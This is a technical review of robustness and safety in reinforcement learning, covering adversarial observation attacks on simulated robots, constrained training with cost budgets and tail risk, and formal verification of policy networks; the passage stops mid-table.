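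Many evaluations still use weaker attacks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) describes robustness testing in reinforcement learning as fragmented and hard to reproduce. The paper's testing library provides three gradient attacks but no learned attackers.

### Testing against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues ran a much larger test. For each of eight training methods on three simulated robots, they trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. They used 776 combinations of settings, each with three random starts, and ran every attack for 1,000 episodes. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The full evaluation took about 33,000 processor-hours, not counting training and selecting the agents.

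The table shows each agent's return without an attack, followed by its lowest return across the three types of attack. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and Walker2d has two legs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
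| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL without SA penalty | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

No method was best on all three robots. Adding SA-Reg improved the worst result of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every robot. Andam and colleagues offer as a theoretical reason that the SA-Reg term also appears in the bounds they derived for both methods. The original WocaR-RL already includes an SA-style penalty, so the WocaR-RL row with SA-Reg is closer to the original than the row without it.

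The older Robust Sarsa attack produced the lowest return in 13 of the 24 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three, although many of the differences were small. Sun and colleagues had found nearly the reverse order. Which attack is strongest evidently depends on the victim and on how carefully researchers tune the attack, so testing with only the most recent one can miss the worst result.

The measured loss exceeded RaC's tolerance in five of the six agents trained with RaC-SA or RaC-Radial, so the tolerance was not a reliable guide to the loss. For RaC-SA on Hopper, the return fell by 53% despite a tolerance of 20%. These losses don't directly violate RaC's constraint, because it applies to the discounted return of a random policy, while the test measured the total return of a deterministic one.

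Each of these "worst" returns is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes before averaging. A policy that failed completely in one episode out of five could therefore score the same as one that never failed.

The reported agents were also selected for performance, so they don't represent typical training runs. Andam and colleagues first chose agents that did well without an attack, then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They ran the full test on the rest and reported the best one for each method and robot. They did not measure how much this selection raised the scores, but the effect could be large. For example, if worst-case returns across training runs were normally distributed with a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the best of ten runs would average about 4,040.

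Li and colleagues, whose 2026 paper proved that adversarial training approaches only a stationary policy, provide some indirect evidence about the effect of selecting agents. They trained 17 agents per method and reported median performance. On HalfCheetah, the worst return was 1,443 for SA-Reg and 2,270 for WocaR-RL, compared with 3,796 and 4,397 for the selected agents. But on Hopper, the medians were slightly higher than the selected agents' results. The two studies used different training settings and numbers of attackers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

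Selecting the best agent is reasonable for a developer who will deploy that exact network, but that agent's performance doesn't indicate what another training run with the same method would produce.

### Why a stronger training adversary can backfire

Training against the strongest adversary that can be found is the most direct way to pursue the worst-case objective. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it raised HalfCheetah's worst return from −213 to 1,079 but cut its normal return from 5,048 to 1,412. On Ant, the normal return fell by 68%.

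Li and colleagues attribute this to how the adversary changes the training objective. Where a policy is fragile, the strongest adversary sharply lowers its score. This creates valleys between the good robust policies, and gradient training can get stuck on the wrong side of one, at a policy that is stable under attack but earns little. In a two-state problem, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at such a policy.

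Their alternative, BARPO, trains against an adversary that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, whether or not this lowers the return. This adversary is weaker, but training against it gave better worst-case results. When both methods included the same amount of ordinary training, the worst return on HalfCheetah was 3,181 after training against the weaker adversary and 1,086 after training against the stronger one. On Ant, the worst returns were 2,825 and 1,185. The differences on Hopper and Walker2d were smaller but in the same direction.

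An exact worst-case policy for one limit on perturbation size would keep its guaranteed return under any smaller limit, because the larger uncertainty set contains the smaller one. But when Schott and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents against gradient attacks of a fixed strength, each agent was robust mainly near that strength. Agents trained on random strengths were robust over a wider range.

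Schott and colleagues' method adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. On a narrow bridge, even a small disturbance may make the task impossible, while in an open field the agent can recover from a large one. The method therefore aims to let the agent still earn the worst-case value plus a share $\alpha$ of the difference between the normal and worst-case values. If an action is worth 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that the agent can still earn 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. This setting gave higher returns than fixed or random strengths at every attack strength tested. But the experiments used only three training runs per setting and no learned attackers. Schott and colleagues left experiments on changed dynamics for later work.

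### What robust training still achieves

Robust training can still be useful when its guarantees are weak. Li and colleagues tested typical agents against six kinds of attack, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The table gives each method's worst average return. BAR-PPO is the version of BARPO built on PPO.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 79 | 336 | −213 | −3,107 |
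| SA-Reg | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 993 | 426 | 1,327 | 2,364 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,171 | 1,064 | 2,270 | 1,830 |
| BAR-PPO | 1,340 | 2,699 | 3,181 | 2,825 |

Every robust method beat ordinary PPO on every robot under attack. The loss in normal performance can also be small. Without an attack, BAR-PPO's return was higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, 4% lower on HalfCheetah, and 7% lower on Ant.

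Robust training can also help with image observations. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Pong, the PA-AD attack made an ordinary agent lose by an average of 19 points, while an agent trained with WocaR-RL still won by 19.7. Zhang and colleagues found that robust training can help even without an attacker. Over 100 normal episodes, some ordinary agents with high median returns occasionally failed badly, while the worst episodes of agents trained with SA-Reg were much better.

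These comparisons are stronger evidence that robust training helps than of how badly a robust policy can perform. All the agents in a comparison face the same kinds of attack, so a large difference between them is informative even if none of the attacks is the strongest possible. But apart from sampling error, each score is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a stronger attack could lower the return further by an unknown amount.

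## Do limits on cost and tail risk hold after training?

Constrained training can bring the mean cost of an episode close to its budget but often leaves the worst episodes far over budget. When Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On locomotion tasks, several methods kept even the worst tenth within budget.

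### Lagrangian training and its lag

A Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost of an episode and $d$ the budget. The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes the price in proportion to the measured violation:

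$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\right)$$

Suppose a robot has a fast route that earns 10 and costs 50, and a slow route that earns 2 and costs nothing. With a budget of 25, the best policy chooses between the routes with equal probability before each episode. On average, it earns 6 and costs 25.

The fast route scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 0.16. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and training always finds the best route for the current $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ climbs by 0.025 per update until it reaches 0.175. The robot then switches to the slow route, $\lambda$ drops to 0.15, and the robot switches back. Over many updates the cost averages 25, but each network has a cost of either 50 or 0, so whether the final network meets the budget depends on when training stops.

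Real networks change more gradually, but the lag remains. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that the multiplier is often too small when a violation begins and too large after the cost has fallen, so training swings between unsafe and overcautious policies. Their method adds a penalty only while the estimated cost exceeds the budget. To avoid overshooting, the penalty is weaker where a small change to the network greatly affects the cost.

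Sampling adds noise to the multiplier that penalizes cost. A policy with a cost of 300 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 30, above the budget of 25. But a batch of 20 episodes has a 12% chance of containing no high-cost episode, and the multiplier then falls when it should rise.

Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost budget of 25. Their own method stayed within budget on all nine. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, exceeded it on four, with costs between 25.5 and 30.5. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the extremes, so they give little information about rare, high-cost episodes. The convergence analysis shows only that the new method reaches an approximate stationary point. The number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ can take 64 times as many.

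### What a zero duality gap proves

For any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the highest achievable value of $L$ is an upper bound on the best return within the budget. In the route example, the bound at $\lambda = 0.16$ is $10 - 0.16 \times (50 - 25) = 6$, which equals the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best return within the budget.

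*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for limits on expected discounted cost. The result requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy stay strictly below every cost limit. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by another policy. The achievable combinations of return and cost therefore form a convex set, even though return is not a concave function of the policy itself.

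The theorem equates two numbers, but a policy that maximises $L$ can still exceed the budget. At $\lambda = 0.16$, the fast route, the slow route and every mixture of them score 6, even though the fast route's cost is twice the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a lack of convexity can't explain this limit of learning from weighted rewards, because the duality gap is zero.

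Calculating the bound also requires finding the best policy for each value of the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues call this maximisation intractable for general policies and say that their theorem does not show how to solve the problem. If gradient training stops at a poor policy, the multiplier adjusts to that policy's cost rather than the best policy's.

The result extends to neural networks that can imitate any policy closely in every state. If the action probabilities in each state differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, the frequencies differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Converting frequencies into costs multiplies this bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.001 can change the discounted cost by up to 10. The result also shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

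Uncertain dynamics can create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range, but zero when that probability is fixed. The least favourable dynamics depend on the policy, so the worst-case cost is no longer linear in the state-action visitation frequencies.

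### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) aims to keep every policy near the budget during training, not just the last one. The main obstacle is that a new policy's cost depends on the states it will visit, while the available data come from the old policy $\pi_k$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate the new cost from the old policy's states:

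$$J_C(\pi) \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]$$

The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is how much more cost follows from action $a$ than from the old policy's usual behaviour in state $s$. The estimate is accurate for small changes to the policy, and its error grows as the new policy diverges from the old one.

Achiam and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. If each update counts that limit as part of the cost, every policy provably stays within the budget, provided the first one does. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the updates become very small. The practical algorithm therefore drops the extra term and simply limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to $\delta$. The guarantee weakens to

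$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C = 0.1$, the cost can exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Limiting the excess to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005.

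Even this bound assumes exact cost advantages and an exact solution to each update. *TRC* (2023) describes how CPO instead solves a simplified problem, with linear approximations of return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which seeks to limit cost in every state with high probability, notes that approximation errors can push an update over its limits. It therefore shrinks each step until the constraints appear to hold, but this check also relies on sampled data.

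The theorems also limit discounted cost, while benchmarks usually count every unsafe step equally. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady cost of 0.25 per step adds up to 250, but its discounted total is about 25 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

### Why learned cost estimates run low

Both CPO and Lagrangian methods use a critic, a network that predicts future cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' predictions with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes with the same policy. The critics consistently underestimated this cost during training, both for CPO and PID Lagrangian, a method designed to reduce the multiplier's oscillations.

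The cause is similar to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the predicted cost is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, averaging 9. With ten such actions, the average is almost exactly 8. This error makes dangerous actions look safe, and it then spreads to the critic's estimates for earlier states.

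The proposed remedy, MICE, stores recently visited unsafe states and adds an artificial cost when the agent gets close to one. If the cost estimates become too high, MICE reduces the artificial cost. Gao and colleagues prove a bound like CPO's, with the expected total artificial cost subtracted from the budget, but the large error term remains. Their proof that the estimates converge to the true cost assumes a table of estimates and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

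In tests on eight tasks, with six random starts each, MICE greatly reduced violations and earned returns similar to or higher than those of the other methods. On the four locomotion tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Adding a constant to every cost estimate did not work as well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. These tests measured mean cost, so they don't show whether MICE also prevents rare episodes with very high costs.

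### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measured that tail directly in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and it incurs a cost for each violation. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate the CVaR at 10%. This average is 100 for the earlier 90/10 policy, which incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten.

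| Task | Algorithm | Cost of worst tenth | Multiple of budget | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
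| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

CPO was the only algorithm to meet the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19. It did so mostly by sacrificing task performance, since its return was about a ninth of the best. The cost in its worst tenth was still 139, higher than in the worst tenth of three algorithms with much higher mean costs.

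The high mean costs in the table may partly reflect the training setup. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 22.6 and a cost of 26.9 for CPO, and a return of 21.8 and a cost of 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. They averaged results from the last 100 rounds of training, whereas Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps and then removed the randomness from each policy before testing it. Better settings might therefore bring the mean cost near 25, but the tail costs of those policies are unknown.

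### Training on the tail or on every episode

A CVaR critic predicts the distribution of future cost instead of just its mean, so the algorithm can penalise actions that risk very high costs. The simplest version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a normal distribution and estimates the average cost in the worst tenth of cases as the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives 63, well below the true value of 100. Quantile critics avoid this assumption by learning several points of the distribution separately. *TRC* builds a CVaR limit into CPO's updates.

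If a policy keeps its CVaR at 10% within 25, at most 1% of its episodes can cost 250 or more. But training enforces only an estimate of CVaR. The critic predicts discounted cost from a given state and action onwards, while the benchmark measures the total cost of each episode.

Sauté RL aims to keep every episode within the budget. It adds the unspent share of the budget, $z$, to what the agent observes:

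$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t/d$$

With a budget of 25, an agent that has incurred a cost of 20 observes $z = 0.2$ and can act more carefully. Once $z$ is negative, the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. If a safe policy exists and the penalty is large enough, an exact solution would almost never exceed the budget. With a finite penalty, though, risking going over budget can still increase the expected return. For example, a shortcut that earns 2 extra points and has a 1% chance of causing a penalty of 100 has an expected penalty of only 1.

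In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Sauté RL kept costs low on locomotion tasks but earned less than MICE.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cost budget with a survival probability. Each unsafe step raises the chance that the agent stops earning reward. This suits tasks such as walking, where a violation signals a bad gait rather than use of a permitted amount of cost, but it doesn't generally limit total cost. Suppose the agent survives an episode of total cost $C$ with probability $e^{-0.1C}$. If 90% of episodes have zero cost, the overall survival probability is about 0.9 whether the others each have a cost of 100 or 1,000, but the mean cost is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

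### Stricter constraints in 38 runs

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on two navigation tasks, with one random start per configuration:

| Constraint | Runs on PointGoal1 | Runs on PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue reward only in states where a critic predicts that the agent can stay safe | 13 | 0 |
| Show the agent its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL | 4 | 0 |
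| Set the multiplier from the costs of the ten latest episodes | 8 | 4 |
| Penalise each action's predicted tail cost with a quantile critic | 4 | 5 |

None of the 16 constrained policies fully tested on PointGoal1 kept the cost of its worst tenth within budget. As the constraints became stricter, returns fell towards zero, while that cost stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. The two methods tried on PointButton1 also had returns near zero, and the cost of their worst tenth was between 200 and 420. The hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger would also discourage the task, but the study did not isolate the cause.

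### Success on locomotion tasks

In the locomotion tasks, simulated robots run forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, their adaptation of an earlier method called ORAC. OQ-SAC trains several critics to predict reward and cost. While collecting data, it shifts actions towards those with higher reward and lower cost under optimistic estimates. The policy itself learns from the critics' average predictions, with a penalty on the worst quarter of predicted costs.

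The table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, again with a budget of 25:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 597 | 581 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 97 | 18 | 180 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 | 34 |

Most entries average three training runs, which can hide failures in individual runs. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in at least one run on every task, and OQ-SAC exceeded it in one of five runs on Walker2d, with a tail cost of 28.3. A safe policy may also be useless at its task, as on Ant, where WCSAC's return was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

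OQ-SAC still met the tail limit on HalfCheetah and Hopper after the researchers removed either its optimistic exploration or its focus on the tail. A simpler way to meet the limit is to train with a lower budget than the real one. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10 and on Hopper with a budget of 5. Its performance on HalfCheetah was lower, though, with a return of 1,693 compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC.

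On HalfCheetah, every tested OQ-SAC episode was within budget, with a median return of 2,931. But OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks it was tested on. On PointPush1, its cost was 20 on average but 204 in the worst tenth of episodes. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were within budget. The difference between HalfCheetah and the navigation tasks may depend on how often a policy can be safe and successful in the same episode.

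A policy that stays within budget in most episodes can still have high costs in its worst ones. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The policy trained with two hazards stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was 116. With one hazard, that cost was still 41.

At least one method controlled tail risk on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task. The two kinds of task differ in many ways, so the experiments can't show which difference matters. Most results also come from only three training runs, too few to estimate reliably how often training would succeed.

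A test of 100 episodes provides only ten for estimating the tail, and the estimate tends to be too low. For the 90/10 policy, the estimate would average about 88 when the true value is 100, because some tests contain fewer than ten bad episodes. If a policy fails once in 500 episodes, a test of this size has an 82% chance of missing the failure. Even a limit on the worst tenth that holds exactly might allow such a failure, because an episode that costs 1,000 and occurs once in 500 adds only 20 to the CVaR at 10%.

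### Limits on the peak cost

For some hazards, one severe violation matters more than the total cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the highest cost in an episode and shows that the duality gap can then be positive even when the dynamics are known.

In the paper's example, an agent can stop for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the average peak cost must not exceed 0.4. A policy that decides independently at each step must stop with a probability of at least 0.2 each time, which limits its total discounted reward to 25.7. The lowest Lagrangian upper bound on total discounted reward is 64.8.

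The gap arises because continuing a second time doesn't raise the peak further. An agent that decided once at the start whether to continue forever, and did so with probability 0.8, would have the same average peak cost and earn 64.8. But a policy based only on the current state can't make later actions depend on that first decision.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore replace the Lagrangian with a different objective. They express reward as a loss between 0 and 1 per step and minimise the larger of two quantities, the total loss divided by a constant $\beta$ and the amount by which the peak cost exceeds its limit. Both are worst-case values over a set of possible dynamics. An exact solution exceeds the limit by at most $1/(\beta(1-\gamma))$.

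One test involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, with $\beta = 25$ and a peak-cost limit of 2. If $\gamma$ was 0.99, the theorem would allow an excess of 4, twice the limit. The policy had trained with small random changes to gravity, and its measured peak cost was zero even under larger ones. A Lagrangian policy trained without such changes exceeded the limit. The new method also met its limit on HalfCheetah under altered gravity. The researchers left for later work whether training converges.

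### Worst-case cost under attack

False observations can raise costs as well as lower returns. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that works like the extra network in WocaR-RL, but predicts the highest cost an attacker could cause instead of the lowest return. At each step, the critic takes the maximum over the actions that a permitted false observation could trigger. The paper proves that the exact solution is the worst-case cost for a limited perturbation. Its printed training formula takes a minimum instead of a maximum, which would estimate the mildest attack, though this may be a misprint.

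The paper's main attacker can gradually increase its perturbations. On a task with a rolling ball, it raised an undefended policy's mean cost from 4.6 to 242, while the defended policy's cost rose only from 0 to 1.6. But a simpler attacker, whose only objective was to maximise cost, raised the defended policy's cost more on all four tasks. On one of them the cost reached 15.6, compared with 3.8 under the attacker the paper calls worst-case. The measured costs are therefore only lower bounds on the worst case.

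### Staying within budget during training

Most constrained methods guarantee safety only once training has converged, if at all. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their method keeps the expected cost within budget in every training episode, with high probability. The method draws many random models of the environment that fit prior knowledge and requires the policy to meet a slightly tighter budget in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the policy meets the original budget in the real environment.

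The proof assumes a known limit on how far reality can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every difference within that limit. It can also require a huge number of random models, because the chance that any one of them is close to the truth shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. With one illustrative choice of constants, 95% confidence takes about 66,000 models for four variables and more than 200 billion for ten. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, including on a real robot, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover those smaller samples. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost, so the 90/10 policy would satisfy it.

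## What can be proved about a trained network?

Three checks were enough to certify the 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors policy. A robot's sensors can give infinitely many readings, so a proof about its network has to cover whole regions of readings at once. Current methods can do this in milliseconds for one decision by a small network. Proofs about whole episodes also need a model of the environment, and they quickly become slower to compute or less informative as the number of state variables or time steps grows.

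### Bounds on a single decision

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Its network scores the actions "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the highest-scoring one. The designer wants a proof that "forward" never scores highest for any sensor reading within a stated distance of the expected one.

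Such a network consists mostly of units that take a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(2a − b), and the inputs a and b can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting b leaves at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Both bounds are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and the unit's output lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

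Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for every score. If the highest possible score for "forward" is below the lowest possible score for "left", the proof is complete.

The ranges are always valid but often too wide. A second unit that computes ReLU(2b − a) also has an output between 0.2 and 0.8, so the interval method puts the sum of the two units between 0.4 and 1.6. The sum is always a + b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The method gives a wider range because it treats the two outputs as independent, even though the first is lowest when a is low and b is high, which is when the second is highest.

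Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies by writing each bound as a formula in the original inputs. In the example, it adds 2a − b to 2b − a and gets the exact range. It loses precision when a ReLU's input $z$ could be either negative or positive. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, one common version encloses the function between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

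With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the bounds at $z = 0$ are 0 and 0.5, although the true output is 0. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that such approximations get looser as the input region grows, and that tighter ones take longer to compute.

Splitting the input region also tightens the bounds. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four smaller squares. Bounding the sum on each square with the interval method gives results that together run from 0.6 to 1.4, which removes half of the excess. But halving every range once gives $2^n$ pieces for $n$ inputs. For the simulated robot Ant, which observes 111 numbers, that is about 2.6 × 10<sup>33</sup> pieces. Practical tools therefore split only the pieces where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

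Exact solvers instead split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs output zero. Within each case, the network is linear and easy to analyse. A network with 128 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>128</sup> cases, though a good solver can rule out many of them at once. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. An exact solver that finishes gives either a proof or a specific input that makes the network choose the wrong action, whereas a method that relies on loose bounds may leave the question open.

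Marzari and colleagues found that tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew. They also report tests of a harder task, mapping the whole region where a network chooses unsafe actions. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method, PREMAP, mapped 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds. On a simulated lunar lander, PREMAP mapped 75.1% in 85 seconds. A partial map can help a designer find faults, but it can't show that the rest of the state space is safe.

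### Using the bounds to choose actions

A robot still has to act when a check shows that its preferred action may be wrong. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) developed CARRL for this situation in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CARRL uses a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, which is the future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It calculates a range for each value over all the states that could have produced the current observation, then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

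For example, a robot might have these two options:

| Action | Value at the observed state | Range over possible true states |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Turn left | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

An ordinary policy goes straight, while CARRL turns left. No action can be worth more than 0.9 in the true state, and turning left is worth at least 0.5. Turning left is therefore at most 0.4 worse than the best action, even though the robot doesn't know the true state. CARRL provides a bound like this as a certificate with every decision.

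The largest network for which Everett and colleagues timed the bounds had two layers of 64 units and chose among 11 actions to steer a simulated vehicle around another moving agent. Each decision took 1.85 milliseconds on average with the bounds and 0.30 without them. In a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, an attack on the observations cut the ordinary policy's score from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200.

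They also used a much larger network to play Pong from images, but without bound propagation. The attacker could only move the ball's apparent position down, by at most seven pixels, so running the network on at most eight possible images gave the exact worst case. An exact check can be practical even for a large network when the uncertainty set is small.

CARRL proves bounds on the network's outputs. To turn these bounds into a guarantee about the robot, Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal values. If each value could be wrong by up to 0.1, the certificate of 0.4 in the example would weaken to 0.6. For a trained network, though, the size of the error is usually unknown. The assumption failed in some tests. When CARRL allowed for very large observation errors, the vehicle kept moving away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues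 attribute this partly to the vehicle entering unfamiliar states, where the network's values were unreliable.

The certificate also covers only the current decision. Optimal values hold only if the agent acts optimally from the next step onwards, and a real attacker can prevent this by falsifying every observation.

### From safe steps to safe episodes

A policy can pass a safety check at every step and still crash. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a verifier proves that its policy always brakes fully when a wall is within 30 metres, whatever the car's speed. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 30 metres, it hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

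Reachability analysis examines the policy and the environment together. It starts with the set of possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the number of steps covered. If one of the sets also lies entirely inside the initial set, the system is safe for any number of steps.

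Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because each step starts from the previous step's result. Suppose a state $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the policy chooses the action $-x/2$, and the next state is their sum, so the state halves at every step. A method that bounds the state and the action separately adds the state's range, [−1, 1], to the action's range, [−0.5, 0.5], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the calculated range extends to about 58 in each direction. Everett notes that some earlier methods made this kind of simplification by assuming that the network could output its extreme values in any state.

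Linear bounds avoid the problem in this example because they keep the link between state and action. With a real network and nonlinear dynamics, some looseness remains in the bounds and builds up. Everett lists systems with many variables, nonlinear or random dynamics, and camera input as open problems for reachability. Marzari and colleagues add that proofs about whole trajectories have no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare how far different methods scale.

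### Proofs through a learned model

Reachability analysis needs equations for the environment, which reinforcement learning normally does without. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduced CAROL, which learns a model of the environment during training and uses it to calculate bounds. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values, such as intervals, instead of single values.

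Their worked example has two steps. The state starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the state it observes. An attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The next state is the state plus the action, plus noise that averages zero, and the reward is also the state plus the action. Leaving out the noise gives these ranges:

| Step | True state | Observation and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
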